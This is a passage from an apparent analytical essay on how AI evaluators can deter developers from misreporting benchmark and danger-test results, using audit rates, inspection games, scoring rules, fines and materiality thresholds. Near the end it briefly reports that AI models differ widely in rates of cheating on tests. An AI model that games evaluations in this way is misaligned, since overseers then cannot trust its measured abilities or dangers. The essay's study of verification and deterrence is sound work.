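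Becker also discussed why relying on rare but severe punishment might fail. Data on seven felonies in US states suggested that offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his model, this means they like risk, so such punishment would deter them less than frequent, mild punishment with the same expected severity. Companies may be more cautious than these offenders, but the bigger obstacle for a non-profit evaluator is that it doesn't set the penalty.

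An evaluator needs fewer audits if other people might expose a misreport. For example, if a developer would gain $2 million from misreporting and face a $3 million penalty if caught, a 30% chance that outsiders expose it, independently of the evaluator, lowers the audit rate needed to deter it from 50% to about 18%. This is another reason to spend less on auditing famous public tests.

The required audit rate also falls if a false report costs more to produce than a true one. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) adds the cost of producing a report to the same condition. The paper's printed inequality mistakenly implies that a more expensive lie takes more auditing to deter, but its payoff formulas give the opposite result. If faking a set of logs costs the developer $500,000 more than handing over real ones, the evaluator in the example needs to audit 37.5% of reports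 instead of 50%. Asking for logs with every report can therefore deter some misreporting even if the evaluator reads only a fraction of them.

Bańka and Chudziak also ran an experiment in which one AI agent proposed financial trades and another approved or rejected them. Few bad trades got through at any audit intensity. This is weak evidence for deterrence, because the approving agent tended to reject borderline proposals that lacked checkable claims, which could have kept bad trades out without much help from the audits.

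Conscience can also deter lying. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) models insurance customers who differ in how much they dislike committing fraud. As the chance of detection rises, customers with stronger scruples stop first, and those with none stop last. Developers probably differ in a similar way, and a company whose staff would object to a false report needs less auditing. An audit rate too low to deter every developer can still prevent some misreports.

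### Why small misreports are harder to deter

A small overstatement can be harder to deter than a large one because it is harder to detect, even though the developer gains less from it.

Take the rerun from the previous section, in which the evaluator tests 420 fresh items and flags a reported 80% if the model solves 322 or fewer. Suppose each point of overstatement is worth $400,000 and every flagged report costs the developer $3 million. The rerun also flags 5% of honest reports, so honesty doesn't fully protect the developer from the penalty. If a is this false-alarm rate, the condition becomes

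q ≥ G ÷ [d × G + (d − a) × F].

| Overstatement | Gain | Chance that the rerun flags it | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | $2m | 80% | 52% |
| 2 points | $0.8m | 27% | 91% |
| 1 point | $0.4m | 13% | No rate deters |

Overstating a score by one point is profitable for a developer even if the evaluator audits every report. A flagged developer loses $3 million, but audits flag only 13% of developers that overstate by a point, compared with 5% of honest ones. Overstating therefore adds $240,000 to the developer's expected loss, which is less than the developer gains from the higher score.

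Raising the penalty would help deter the one-point misreport, but it would also punish honest developers more for bad luck. The evaluator could instead use a larger test, or check the developer's records after each flag, before anyone imposes a penalty. The records check would clear most of the honest developers, but it would also clear a dishonest one whose misreport left no trace.

### Auditing the highest claims most

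So far the evaluator has audited every report at the same rate. But a developer with a mediocre model gains more by claiming 95% than by claiming 72%, so the evaluator should audit the higher claim more often.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a similar problem in finance. A firm reports its project's return to an investor, and it has a reason to understate that return because it pays the investor less when it reports a low one. In Townsend's basic model, the investor therefore audits every reported return below a certain level and none above it.

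Townsend then showed that auditing every bad report can be wasteful. Suppose a project returns either $10 million or $4 million, and the firm owes $6 million after a good year and $3 million after a bad one. After a good year, an honest firm keeps $4 million. A firm that falsely reports a bad year keeps $7 million if it isn't audited and nothing if it is. If the firm cares only about expected money, auditing 43% of bad reports is enough to make lying unprofitable. This is the deterrence condition again, with a gain of $3 million, a penalty of $4 million and perfect detection.

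*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) applies the idea to scores. In its example, students take an exam at home and report their own marks, and the teacher can have some of them retake it under supervision. The teacher wants to grade each student accurately with as few retakes as possible.

The paper sets three requirements. Honesty must be each student's best choice whatever the others do. No honest student may get a grade below their true mark. No grade may fall below −x, where x is the largest penalty the rules allow. Scores run from 0 to 1.

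Applied to developers, their method works as follows:

1. The evaluator announces a cutoff, c.
2. It credits any developer that reports a score of c or less with c, and doesn't audit it.
3. If a developer reports a higher score, t, the evaluator audits it with probability (t − c) ÷ (t + x).
4. If there is no audit, or the audit confirms the report, the developer gets credit for t.
5. If the audit shows that the report is false, the developer gets −x.

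With a cutoff of 0.7 and x at 0, the evaluator audits a report of 0.8 with probability 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5%. It audits a report of 0.9 about 22% of the time and a perfect score 30% of the time.

The formula makes every lie equally unrewarding. A developer that falsely reports t expects a credit of

t − [(t − c) ÷ (t + x)] × (t + x) = c.

A developer could get at least c by telling the truth, so it gains nothing by lying. Even when x is 0, the penalty is substantial, because a developer caught lying loses credit for its whole score, not just the part it made up.

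A higher cutoff requires fewer audits but makes the credited scores less accurate. Suppose five models have true scores of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and their developers report honestly.

| Cutoff (c) | Largest penalty (x) | Expected audits | Average excess credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | None |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.27 | None |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 6 points |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.56 | None |

Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the number of audits by almost three-quarters. But the evaluator then credits the two weakest models with 70%, so buyers can no longer tell them from the third. That may be a good trade if buyers care only about the leading models.

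Meir and colleagues prove that no method that meets their requirements can do better on both excess credit and audit frequency. If c is the most credit a liar can expect, honest developers must also get at least c, or they would lie, and this sets the minimum excess credit. An honest developer that reports t must also get at least t when there is no audit, so keeping a liar's expected credit down to c requires auditing at least as often as the formula specifies.

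Tolerating some error reduces the auditing needed by an amount that depends on how scores are distributed. For US college admission tests, Meir and colleagues calculate that verifying 20% of students would keep the average excess below 5% of the grade. In their income tax example, where the authority can take at most all of a cheater's income, auditing 30% of the population would produce no error, and auditing 14.6% would produce an average error of 0.003 on the 0-to-1 scale.

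An evaluator that doesn't know the spread of true scores in advance can set each developer's cutoff from the other developers' reports. With n participants, this adds at most 1/n to the guaranteed limit on the average excess. The increase is negligible with a million taxpayers but could be more than eight points with 12 developers.

The method needs care with danger tests, where developers want low scores. Reversed for these tests, a cutoff of 0.7 would credit every model that scores 30% or more with exactly 30%. If a safeguard is required at 50%, a model with a true score of 60% would not get one, even if its developer reported honestly. The evaluator would have to set the cutoff above the score that triggers the safeguard. Even then, the formula would audit too little, because it assumes every point is worth the same to the developer, while the point that removes a safeguard is worth far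 more than the others. The basic condition, with the value of avoiding the safeguard as the gain, is a better guide.

### When the audit is noisy

The cutoff method assumes that an audit reveals the exact true score. But if a developer honestly reports 80%, a rerun might give 78%, and the evaluator would then punish the developer.

To get around this, Meir and colleagues use a proper scoring rule, which awards credit so that people maximize their expected credit by reporting their true average. In their simplest version, the evaluator audits a report of t with probability t. If the developer isn't audited, it gets t + 0.25. If it is audited and scores s, it gets 2s − 0.75, whatever it reported. A higher report earns more without an audit but makes an audit more likely.

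If the model's true score is 0.75 and the developer reports t, the developer's expected credit is 0.25 + 1.5t − t², which is highest at t = 0.75. Random error in the audit doesn't change this, as long as the audit gives the right score on average.

However, the evaluator has to audit this developer 75% of the time, compared with less than 7% under the cutoff of 0.7 with perfect audits. An honest developer gets an average credit of 0.8125, more than six points too high. If the developer overstates its score by five points, reporting 0.80, its expected credit falls by only a quarter of a point, to 0.81, and a favourable headline would easily make up for that.

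More elaborate versions reduce the excess credit, but they need penalties that take the developer's credit below zero. Without such penalties, Meir and colleagues suspect that no rule does better than a simple mixture of auditing everyone and giving everyone full credit. An evaluator is probably better off making its audits less noisy, for instance by getting the developer's exact settings, than designing a more elaborate credit rule to handle the noise.

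### An evaluator that cannot commit

All of these methods rely on commitment. An evaluator that can't commit decides case by case whether an audit is worth its cost.

Suppose an audit costs k, and the evaluator values catching a misreport at B. If a share m of reports are false, an audit brings in m × d × B on average, so the evaluator wants to audit only if this is at least k. This gives what game theorists call an inspection game:

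- If misreports are common, the evaluator wants to audit everything, and developers become honest.
- If misreports are rare, the evaluator stops auditing, and developers start misreporting again.
- The two sides balance only when developers misreport just often enough to make an audit worth its cost.

At that point, the share of false reports is

m = k ÷ (d × B).

If an audit costs $100,000, catching a false report is worth $1 million and d is 80%, then 12.5% of reports are false. Developers must also be indifferent between honesty and misreporting, so the deterrence condition sets the audit rate. With a gain of $2 million from misreporting and a penalty of $3 million, the evaluator audits half the reports.

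The penalty doesn't appear in the formula for m. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* and other work on the game discuss this odd result, and *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes it as a challenge to deterrence policy, because neither the penalty nor the gain affects the crime rate. If the penalty rises to $18 million, developers become more cautious at first. The evaluator then finds fewer misreports per audit and cuts back to auditing one report in eight, which leaves developers indifferent between honest and false reporting, and the share of false reports returns to 12.5%.

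| Per 100 reports | F = $3m, no commitment | F = $18m, no commitment | F = $3m, commitment | F = $18m, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 50 | 12.5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Audit cost | $5m | $1.25m | $5m | $1.25m |
| Misreports | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misreports that audits miss | 7.5 | 11.25 | 0 | 0 |

If the evaluator can't commit to an audit rate, the higher penalty leaves readers worse off, because the number of misreports stays the same and the evaluator exposes fewer of them. If it can commit, the higher penalty saves $3.75 million and developers still report honestly. The audit rates in the two cases are practically the same, since an evaluator that can commit only has to audit very slightly more than the rate at which developers are indifferent between reporting honestly and misreporting. Commitment prevents misreporting because developers are certain that the evaluator won't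 cut back on audits.

The inspection game is a simplification. It treats every launch as a separate encounter, whereas real evaluators deal with the same dozen developers repeatedly and can build a reputation for auditing. An evaluator may also care about accurate scores for their own sake, not only about catching misreporting. But the temptation to audit less is realistic, particularly for an organisation that has to show its funders results.

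Commitment matters less when audits are cheap. If rerunning a public test costs $5,000 in computing and staff time, the share of false reports in the example falls to 0.6%. But if an audit costs $100,000 and has only a 10% chance of catching a false report, the evaluator has no reason to audit unless every report is false. Many danger tests are probably closer to this second case.

### How an evaluator can bind itself

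Insurers have the same difficulty. Suppose investigating a $5,000 claim costs $1,000. The investigation pays for itself only if the chance of fraud is at least 20%. If a tough policy has already cut fraud to 5%, each investigation saves just $250 on average. Dionne and colleagues conclude that an insurer has to commit to investigating some claims at a loss, because those investigations deter other customers from fraud.

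An evaluator could do this by paying for audits in advance. If a funder gives it money for 50 audits and takes back anything unspent, the evaluator saves nothing by skipping one. It could also choose which reports to audit by public lottery, so that anyone can see which developers it drew and ask what it found. Townsend similarly uses a machine or urn that both sides know will produce the agreed odds.

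A contract could also make the evaluator pay a penalty for each audit it skips. In the example, where an audit costs $100,000 and every report is honest, any penalty above $100,000 would make skipping an audit cost more than doing it. Publishing the result of every audit, including the many that find nothing, would help too, because developers could then check that the audit rate hasn't fallen.

In the inspection game, paying the evaluator's staff for each misreport they catch reduces misreporting. Doubling the value of a catch to $2 million halves the share of false reports to 6.25%. But *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* finds that the effects of incentives are again counterintuitive when the inspector can commit by moving first. An evaluator paid for each catch might choose an audit rate slightly too low to deter misreports, because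 it needs some to catch. A fixed fee for each completed audit avoids this problem.

The evaluator also has to commit to acting on what it finds, because the risk of getting caught won't deter a developer that expects no penalty. It could announce before the audit that it will publish any discrepancy above its materiality threshold within, say, 30 days. It would then have to decline contracts that let the developer block publication.

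### Fines

Laws on frontier AI provide for fines, but the fines vary greatly in size, and each law covers only certain false statements.

| Law | Maximum fine | False statements covered |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | $1 million per violation | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework |
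| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | False statements by large developers under the act's safety rules |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to the European Commission at its request |

None of these provisions specifically addresses an inflated coding score in a launch post. General laws against deceptive advertising or misleading investors might apply, but a prosecutor would have to show more than that the developer reported a favorable run out of several.

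Even for danger results, the American fines are small compared with what a developer could gain. Suppose a low danger score lets a company launch a month earlier, which is worth $50 million. With a fine of $1 million, misreporting is profitable unless the chance of exposure is at least 98%. If an audit catches a misreport 80% of the time, the evaluator can't reach that level even by auditing every report. If the gain were $2 million, the evaluator would have to audit 83% of reports to deter misreporting.

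The European maximum is large enough to change this. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, and auditing about one report in ten would deter a misreport worth $50 million. But the expected fine could be much lower than the maximum. If only one exposed misreport in five led to a fine of that size and the rest led to none, the expected penalty would be $120 million and the audit rate needed would rise to 37%. The rule also covers only information the Commission has requested, so a developer can mislead the public in a blog post without breaking it.

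### Lost reputation

Because American fines are so low, deterrence in the United States depends mostly on customers, investors and staff losing trust in a developer caught misreporting. There is no good estimate of how much this loss of trust costs a developer, but the deterrence condition gives the amount needed to deter misreporting. If an evaluator audits 10% of reports and exposes 80% of the misreports among them, the chance of exposure is 8%, and the penalty has to be 11.5 times the gain. To deter a misreport worth $2 million, exposure would have to cost the developer $23 million in lost business.

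That is possible for a company with billions in revenue, but there are reasons to doubt it. Customers mainly want a model that works, and they can try it themselves. They may also forgive a misreport that looks like an accident or that they think every company commits. Meta lost credibility over Llama 4, but the released model also ranked far below the version Meta had entered on Chatbot Arena, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the misreport and how much from having a weaker model.

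Reputational damage can also discourage developers from correcting honest mistakes. Suppose a developer discovers a mistake after publishing a score. If it corrects the score, it loses the $2 million gain and suffers $1 million in embarrassment. If it keeps quiet, it risks the usual $3 million penalty. The evaluator now has to audit 75% of reports to make the correction worthwhile, compared with 50% if corrections caused no embarrassment. Evaluators and journalists who treat a voluntary correction like a scandal therefore make concealment more attractive. They should encourage corrections like OpenAI's revision of its health scores after 19 days.

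### Whether developers have much reason to mislead

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have "only weak incentives to mislead" in reports on how they use AI models internally, because the law makes them publish a safety framework. This creates a written record that regulators can hold against a company if a claim later turns out to be false. The argument is about these internal-use reports, not the tables of evaluation results published when a model launches.

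A written record makes it harder for a company to deny what it said. But it doesn't reduce the gain from misleading people, and it leads to a penalty only if someone discovers the truth. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty has to be 19 times the gain to deter misreporting. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may find the reports hard to verify, and that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check.

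They also describe several ways a developer might gain from misreporting, though they don't call them gains. Admitting that its models work with little human oversight could attract regulators, and revealing weak safeguards could damage its reputation. They also warn that a duty to publish might discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely, in case they have to disclose something unfavourable.

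The claim is more convincing for results that outsiders can easily check. A developer that inflates its score on a famous public test gains a little and will probably get caught, which is consistent with Epoch AI not finding large gaps on GPQA Diamond. For internal tests, the strength of the claim depends on how much access outsiders get. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since let METR assess their most capable internal models. A developer that expects this kind of assessment has much less reason to mislead than one that expects only a written record, provided it can't predict which claims the assessors will check.

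## Whether some misreporting should be tolerated

Deterrence costs money and some misreports do little harm, so an evaluator may do better to put up with a few. Tolerance can mean three things:

- Leaving reports unaudited. The evaluator doesn't look, knowing that some of the reports it skips will be false.
- Ignoring small discrepancies. The evaluator looks, finds a gap below its materiality threshold and takes no action.
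- Sparing offenders. The evaluator catches a developer in a serious misreport and lets the matter drop.

Four arguments support leaving reports unaudited or ignoring small discrepancies, but none of them supports letting offenders go unpunished. Dollar figures in this section are illustrative unless a source is named.

### When deterrence costs more than the harm

The simplest argument for tolerating some misreporting is that preventing it costs money the evaluator could spend on something else, and most misreports do limited harm. If preventing certain misreports would cost more than the harm they would do, the evaluator should leave those reports unaudited.

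In the main example from the previous section, deterrence required auditing half of all reports. At $100,000 per audit, that costs an average of $50,000 per published report. Suppose 10% of developers would misreport if nobody audited them. If each misreport does $3 million of harm, deterrence prevents $300,000 of harm per report, which is well above its cost. If each does $300,000 of harm, deterrence prevents only $30,000 of harm per report, which is $20,000 less than the evaluator spends on audits.

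| Share of developers that would misreport | Harm per misreport above which deterrence pays |
|---|---|
| 1% | $5m |
| 10% | $500,000 |
| 30% | $167,000 |

An evaluator that judges each audit only by what it finds will tolerate too much misreporting. If 10% of reports are false and an audit detects a false report 80% of the time, each audit has an 8% chance of exposing a misreport. Even if exposure undid all the harm, the audit would pay for itself only when a misreport does at least $1.25 million of harm. When a misreport does between $500,000 and $1.25 million of harm, auditing half the reports is worth the cost, even though each audit taken alone appears not to be.

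Financial auditors already accept this reasoning. They promise "reasonable assurance", which leaves some risk of material misstatement for reasons of economic efficiency (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025, *The State of Audit Quality*). Alger and Ma (2003) reach a similar conclusion about health insurance. In their model, a doctor and a patient may collude against the insurer, and deterring collusion is optimal only if the doctor is quite likely to be dishonest.

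The argument's weak point is its assumption that the 10% rate of misreporting is fixed. The rate may rise once developers notice that nobody checks. Lammers and Schiller (2010) make a related criticism of the standard models of insurance fraud, which assume that people are selfish and amoral and weigh only expected gains and penalties. If attitudes also matter, years of unpunished misreporting could change them. If the rate rises to 30% and each misreport does $300,000 of harm, the average harm is $90,000 per report, and the evaluator should have paid the $50,000.

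The evaluator could watch for this by auditing a few reports at random, but that would give only a rough estimate. Even if sixty audits found nothing, about 6% of reports could still be false, and at $100,000 each, those audits would cost $6 million. The cost argument is therefore sound for errors that do little harm, such as a few points on a crowded coding table, but the evaluator has to keep checking its estimate of the temptation to misreport.

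### Schemes in which exaggeration is cheaper than honesty

Economists have found that the best payment scheme sometimes leaves room for exaggeration. Their models share four assumptions:

1. One side is paid according to what it reports.
2. The other side sees the report but can't separate the true part from the inflated part.
3. Inflating a report uses up resources, and the cost rises faster than the amount of inflation.
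4. Removing all inflation would mean making the payment less sensitive to the truth, or paying people more to be honest.

*Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies* (Crocker and Tennyson, 1999) describes an insurer that sees the size of a claim but not the size of the loss, and a claimant who can spend resources to inflate the claim. Suppose exaggerating by e thousand dollars costs the claimant e² ÷ 4 thousand dollars in effort and fake receipts. If the insurer pays 80 cents for each extra dollar claimed, the claimant does best to exaggerate by $1,600, which brings in $1,280 and costs $640. At 50 cents per dollar, the exaggeration falls to $1,000. It disappears only if the insurer pays nothing extra for a larger claim, but then the policy no longer insures anyone against a large loss.

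Crocker and Morgan (1998), in *Is Honesty the Best Policy*, study this trade-off and find that the best insurance contract can allow some exaggeration. Insurers should therefore pay a smaller part of a claim when the loss is easy to exaggerate. Crocker and Tennyson found this pattern in settlements for car accident injuries.

Bougheas and Worrall (2001), in *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, show how exaggeration can even save money. A regulator hires a firm for a public project and sees only the firm's total reported cost, which may include padding. In their simplest example, the true cost is equally likely to be $10 million or $12 million (both raised here by $10 million for realism), and padding the accounts by x million dollars costs the firm x² ÷ 8 million dollars.

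If the regulator allows no padding, it pays a high-cost firm $12 million. A low-cost firm could then spend $0.5 million to fake $2 million of costs and keep $1.5 million. To make this firm report honestly, the regulator has to let it earn the same $1.5 million.

Now suppose the regulator expects a high-cost firm to report $13 million and pays it $12.125 million, which covers its true cost and the $125,000 it spends on padding. A low-cost firm that wants this payment has to fake $3 million of costs, which is much more expensive, so it would keep only $1 million. The regulator can therefore pay the low-cost firm less to report honestly.

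| | No padding | $1m of padding by high-cost firms |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a high-cost firm | $12m | $12.125m |
| Payment to a low-cost firm | $11.5m | $11m |
| Average payment | $11.75m | $11.56m |

The scheme wastes $125,000 on false accounts half the time and still comes out ahead. Bougheas and Worrall draw the legal conclusion that evidence of padding isn't by itself evidence that a firm broke its contract, if the contract's designer allowed for padding.

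An AI evaluator doesn't pay developers, so it has no payments to save on. But customers reward high scores, and they can't easily stop. *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation* (Crocker and Slemrod, 2006) finds that pay tied to reported earnings can't make managers both maximise profits and report them honestly, so an efficient contract has to tolerate some manipulation. Likewise, if customers ignored benchmark scores, developers would have no reason to inflate them but also less reason to improve their models.

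Padding helped the regulator because large lies were disproportionately expensive, an assumption that fits AI badly. On a cheap public test, a developer that picks the best of five runs pays next to nothing for the four extra runs, and fabricating a record of a 90% score costs no more than fabricating one of 80%.

Auditing also weakens the case for tolerance in Bougheas and Worrall's own model. If the regulator can pay to uncover padding and the price isn't too high, it audits the firms that report high costs and reimburses only their true costs. Only low-cost firms that the regulator doesn't audit still pad their costs. Bougheas and Worrall assume that the regulator keeps its promise to audit and that audits are perfect, and an AI evaluator can't take either for granted. Still, their model supports tolerance mainly as a substitute for audits that cost too much, which is close to the cost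 argument.

### An allowance that everyone knows about

Materiality thresholds in financial auditing let managers misstate their accounts by just under the threshold, which critics say invites abuse. According to accounting theory, however, if all managers are expected to use the full allowance, anyone who wants to gain an advantage has to exceed it, where audits are more likely to catch them.

Suppose each point of overstatement is worth $400,000 to a developer and raises the developer's chance of being caught by four percentage points. Getting caught costs $5 million, including the lost gain. If no overstatement is tolerated, overstating by one point earns $400,000 and has an expected cost of $200,000, so the developer overstates its result.

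Now suppose the evaluator announces that it will ignore overstatements of up to two points. Every developer overstates by two points, readers subtract two points from every score, and nobody gains. To look one point better than it is, a developer must overstate by three points, which carries a 12% chance of getting caught and an expected loss of $600,000, more than the $400,000 it would gain.

| Advantage the developer wants to fake | Gain | Expected loss without an allowance | Expected loss with a two-point allowance |
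|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $0.4m | $0.2m | $0.6m |
| 2 points | $0.8m | $0.4m | $0.8m |
| 3 points | $1.2m | $0.6m | $1.0m |

The allowance stops developers from misreporting a result by one point and removes any gain from misreporting by two. It doesn't stop them from misreporting by three points, but it cuts the gain from doing so by two-thirds. The allowance works because audits are weakest on the first couple of points of misreporting, and it makes those points worthless to the developer.

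The allowance also works only because the penalty is limited. If getting caught cost more than $10 million, a developer would lose money on even a one-point lie, so no allowance would be needed. A non-profit evaluator can't set the penalty, so this condition does apply to it.

The other conditions are harder to meet. Every reader has to know about the two points and subtract them, and anyone who doesn't will overestimate every model. Readers who do subtract will think an honest developer that reports its true 75% scored 73%, so that developer has to inflate its score to be understood correctly. Keeping the allowance secret would make things worse, because developers would guess at it differently and readers wouldn't know what to subtract.

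The argument also assumes that audits measure the overstatement exactly. In the earlier 420-item rerun, a developer that overstated by two points had a 27% chance of being flagged, so the evaluator would sometimes punish developers that stayed within the allowance. It could avoid this by widening the threshold, but that would invite developers to overstate by more.

Auditors may also work less hard when they know that small errors don't matter. In Bleibtreu's model of company accounts, private auditors put in less effort when everyone expects the regulator to be lenient, and managers manipulate more as a result. Share prices in the model stay as accurate as before, because investors who know how lenient the regulator is can correct for it, much as readers correct for the allowance here. An evaluator could maintain its auditors' effort by specifying in their contracts how many items they must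 test.

An evaluator shouldn't create an allowance just to get this effect, since better audits achieve it without forcing honest developers to inflate their results. But every evaluator has some threshold, if only because of noise, and the argument shows that a known threshold does less damage than its critics fear.

### Penalties that start from zero

If the penalty for misreporting grows smoothly from zero as misreports get larger, developers will always benefit from a small enough misreport, even though it seems fair to punish small misreports lightly and large ones heavily.

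Suppose again that each point of overstatement is worth $400,000 to the developer, and that the penalty is proportional to the square of the overstatement. While the overstatement is small, the penalty then barely rises with each increase, but the developer still gains the full $400,000 per point.

| Penalty for overstating by one point | Most profitable overstatement | Profit from it |
|---|---|---|
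| $100,000 | 2 points | $400,000 |
| $1m | 0.2 points | $40,000 |
| $10m | 0.02 points | $4,000 |

Making the penalty ten times as harsh cuts the overstatement to a tenth but never eliminates it. An evaluator that uses such a penalty can therefore limit the error in developers' reports, but can't make the reports fully honest.

deVadoss proves a result of this kind for a different sort of report. A company that wants a certificate for its AI system declares what mix of situations the system will face, and the auditor draws its test cases from the declared mix. Imagine that the system fails on 2% of routine requests and 12% of hard ones, and that half its real requests are hard. Its true failure rate is 7%. If the company declares that only 5% of requests are hard, the auditor will see a failure rate of about 2.5%, well under a limit of 5%.

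In deVadoss's scheme, the regulator later observes the real requests and charges a penalty based on the squared difference between the declared and actual mix. If a slight shift in the declaration raises the chance of certification at a steady rate, some misdeclaration is profitable however heavily the regulator weights the penalty. The upper limit on its size is proportional to one over the square root of the weight, so quadrupling the weight halves the limit.

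His simulation shows that this may matter little. He invented 500 deployments, 421 of which failed too often to deserve a certificate, and set a certificate's value at 1.

| Penalty weight | Companies that declare truthfully | Undeserved certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.2% |

Some of the simulated companies were exactly truthful because they could choose only from a fixed set of declarations. At a weight of 10, about one company in eight still misreported, but undeserved certificates were almost as rare as if every company had been honest. A weight of 1.33 was enough to make the median company truthful, but one in ten needed a weight of about 14 or more, and the highest weight needed was 939. A regulator concerned with undeserved certificates therefore has no reason to raise the weight that far to eliminate the remaining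 misreporting.

If audits were perfect, the evaluator could deter even small misreports by replacing its penalty that starts from zero with a fixed penalty for any misreport, because a developer wouldn't risk $3 million to gain 0.02 points.

When audits are noisy, a fixed penalty also punishes some honest developers. In the 420-item rerun, honest developers have a 5% chance of being flagged, and overstatement at first raises that chance by about 5.5 percentage points per point. If the evaluator audits every report, a fixed penalty of about $7.2 million would make any overstatement unprofitable. But honest developers would also pay it when falsely flagged, at an average cost of $360,000 per report. Perfect honesty is therefore possible here, unlike under deVadoss's penalty, but because of the cost of false alarms, it is usually better to ignore the smallest discrepancies.

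### Whether a better rule would make truth pay

The *revelation principle* in economics gives a general reason to be suspicious of rules that rely on lying. If a rule leads people to misreport in a predictable way, the designer can replace it with one that has the same outcome and gives everyone a reason to tell the truth. The new rule treats each true report as the old rule treated the misreport that person would have made. If every developer overstates its score by two points and readers subtract two, the evaluator could instead ask for true scores, which readers would not need to adjust.

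The principle may not remove the need for tolerance, because it covers only what people say, and some misreporting is something they do. Bougheas and Worrall use the principle in their model. The firm could truthfully tell the regulator its type, but a high-cost firm would still pad its accounts, because padding makes it expensive to imitate.

The principle also requires a designer that can commit to how it will use truthful reports. *Insurance Fraud in a Rothschild–Stiglitz World* points out that the traditional designs in which everybody does best by telling the truth depend on this commitment. A developer might admit to an evaluator that its model scored 52% on a danger test if the evaluator had promised a moderate response. If the developer expects the evaluator to respond with the harshest safeguards, it has a reason to report 48%.

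*Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) offers a partial remedy when an auditor can't commit to how often it will audit. The agent reports to a mediator, who randomly selects a contract. The auditor sees the contract but not the report, so it has less information to use against the agent. In AI evaluation, a trusted third party could receive the developer's full results and tell the evaluator only which audit plan to follow. The developer would have to trust the mediator, and the mediator would have to keep the results secret from an evaluator with a strong incentive to see them.

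The same reward may also have to encourage both effort and honest reporting. *Optimal contract under moral hazard with soft information* (Roger, 2012) studies an agent who must be motivated to work hard and who alone sees the result. With so few instruments, no contract makes the agent report truthfully in every case. Developers reporting benchmark scores are in the same position, since both a better model and a more flattering account of it increase sales.

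A launch table also limits what developers can report, because it has room for only one number per test. They can't give a result as "80% on our best run, about 75% on average" unless the format allows it. Asking for the average, the number of runs and the settings would make some misreports unnecessary, and would be far less burdensome than any of the penalties above.

### Cases that strain the arguments

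The clearest exception to tolerance is a misreport that hides a catastrophic danger. Near a threshold that triggers safeguards, even a small discrepancy can do enormous harm, so the evaluator should tolerate almost none there. Three of the arguments for tolerance don't apply in that case, because they assume that small discrepancies do little harm. Povel and Strobl reach a comparable conclusion about managers who manipulate accounts. In their model, shareholders can benefit from some manipulation, but if it is expected to cost the company too much, the best contract prevents all of it.

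Preventing every such misreport may be impossible, however, because audits of danger tests may be too weak to deter misreporting no matter how often they are done. The evaluator can instead stop relying on the report and urge regulators and customers to treat the danger as present until the developer shows otherwise. This removes most of the developer's gain from a low score.

Competition can also lead developers to inflate scores even when this leaves them all worse off. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and inflating a score costs $200,000 but takes $1 million of profit from the rival. If one inflates, the other loses $1 million by staying honest but only $200,000 by inflating too. Both therefore inflate, and each ends up with $200,000 less than if neither had.

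This undermines the estimate in the cost argument. If 10% of developers are tempted to misreport and the other 90% have to follow them, everyone misreports. Deterring that 10% then prevents ten times as many misreports, so the harm a misreport must do to make spending $50,000 per report worthwhile falls from $500,000 to $50,000.

If every developer inflates its scores, readers can correct for it as long as the inflation is uniform. When everyone adds four points, the ranking stays the same and readers learn to subtract four. But if the inflation varies at random between zero and eight points, readers who subtract four will be right on average but wrong about particular models. A model that is truly three points better than its rival will appear worse about one time in five.

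Inflation in AI evaluation results seems to vary between developers and models, so readers can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every score. Meta tested many more private variants on Chatbot Arena than Google or the academic laboratories did, and Gray Swan found that rates of cheating differ widely between models.

If nobody can estimate the harm from a misreport, the evaluator can instead calculate how much harm would justify the cost of deterrence. When 10% of developers are tempted to misreport, deterrence that costs $50,000 per report is worthwhile if a misreport does more than $500,000 of harm. A misreport that hides a missing safeguard passes that threshold if the safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by more than 1 in 2,000. People may be able to judge whether the reduction is that large even if they can't estimate it.

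If they can't, auditing unnecessarily is the less expensive mistake. It wastes $50,000 per report if misreports are harmless, while not auditing loses $1 million per report if each misreport does $10 million of harm. An evaluator that sees even a 5% chance of that $10 million harm, and otherwise expects none, should pay for audits, provided they are good enough to deter misreporting.

### Sparing a developer that has been caught

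None of the four arguments supports tolerating a serious misreport once a developer has been caught. The cost argument is about saving the money an audit would cost, which the evaluator has already spent by then. The other three justify tolerating small misreports only if large ones are punished. Without that punishment, developers in the allowance example would overstate their results by as much as they liked.

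Leniency also makes auditing more expensive. If the evaluator in the main example lets half of the developers it catches keep their gains and pay nothing, it has to audit every report to deter misreporting, and the cost rises from $50,000 to $100,000 per report. If it spares more than half, even auditing every report won't deter misreporting.

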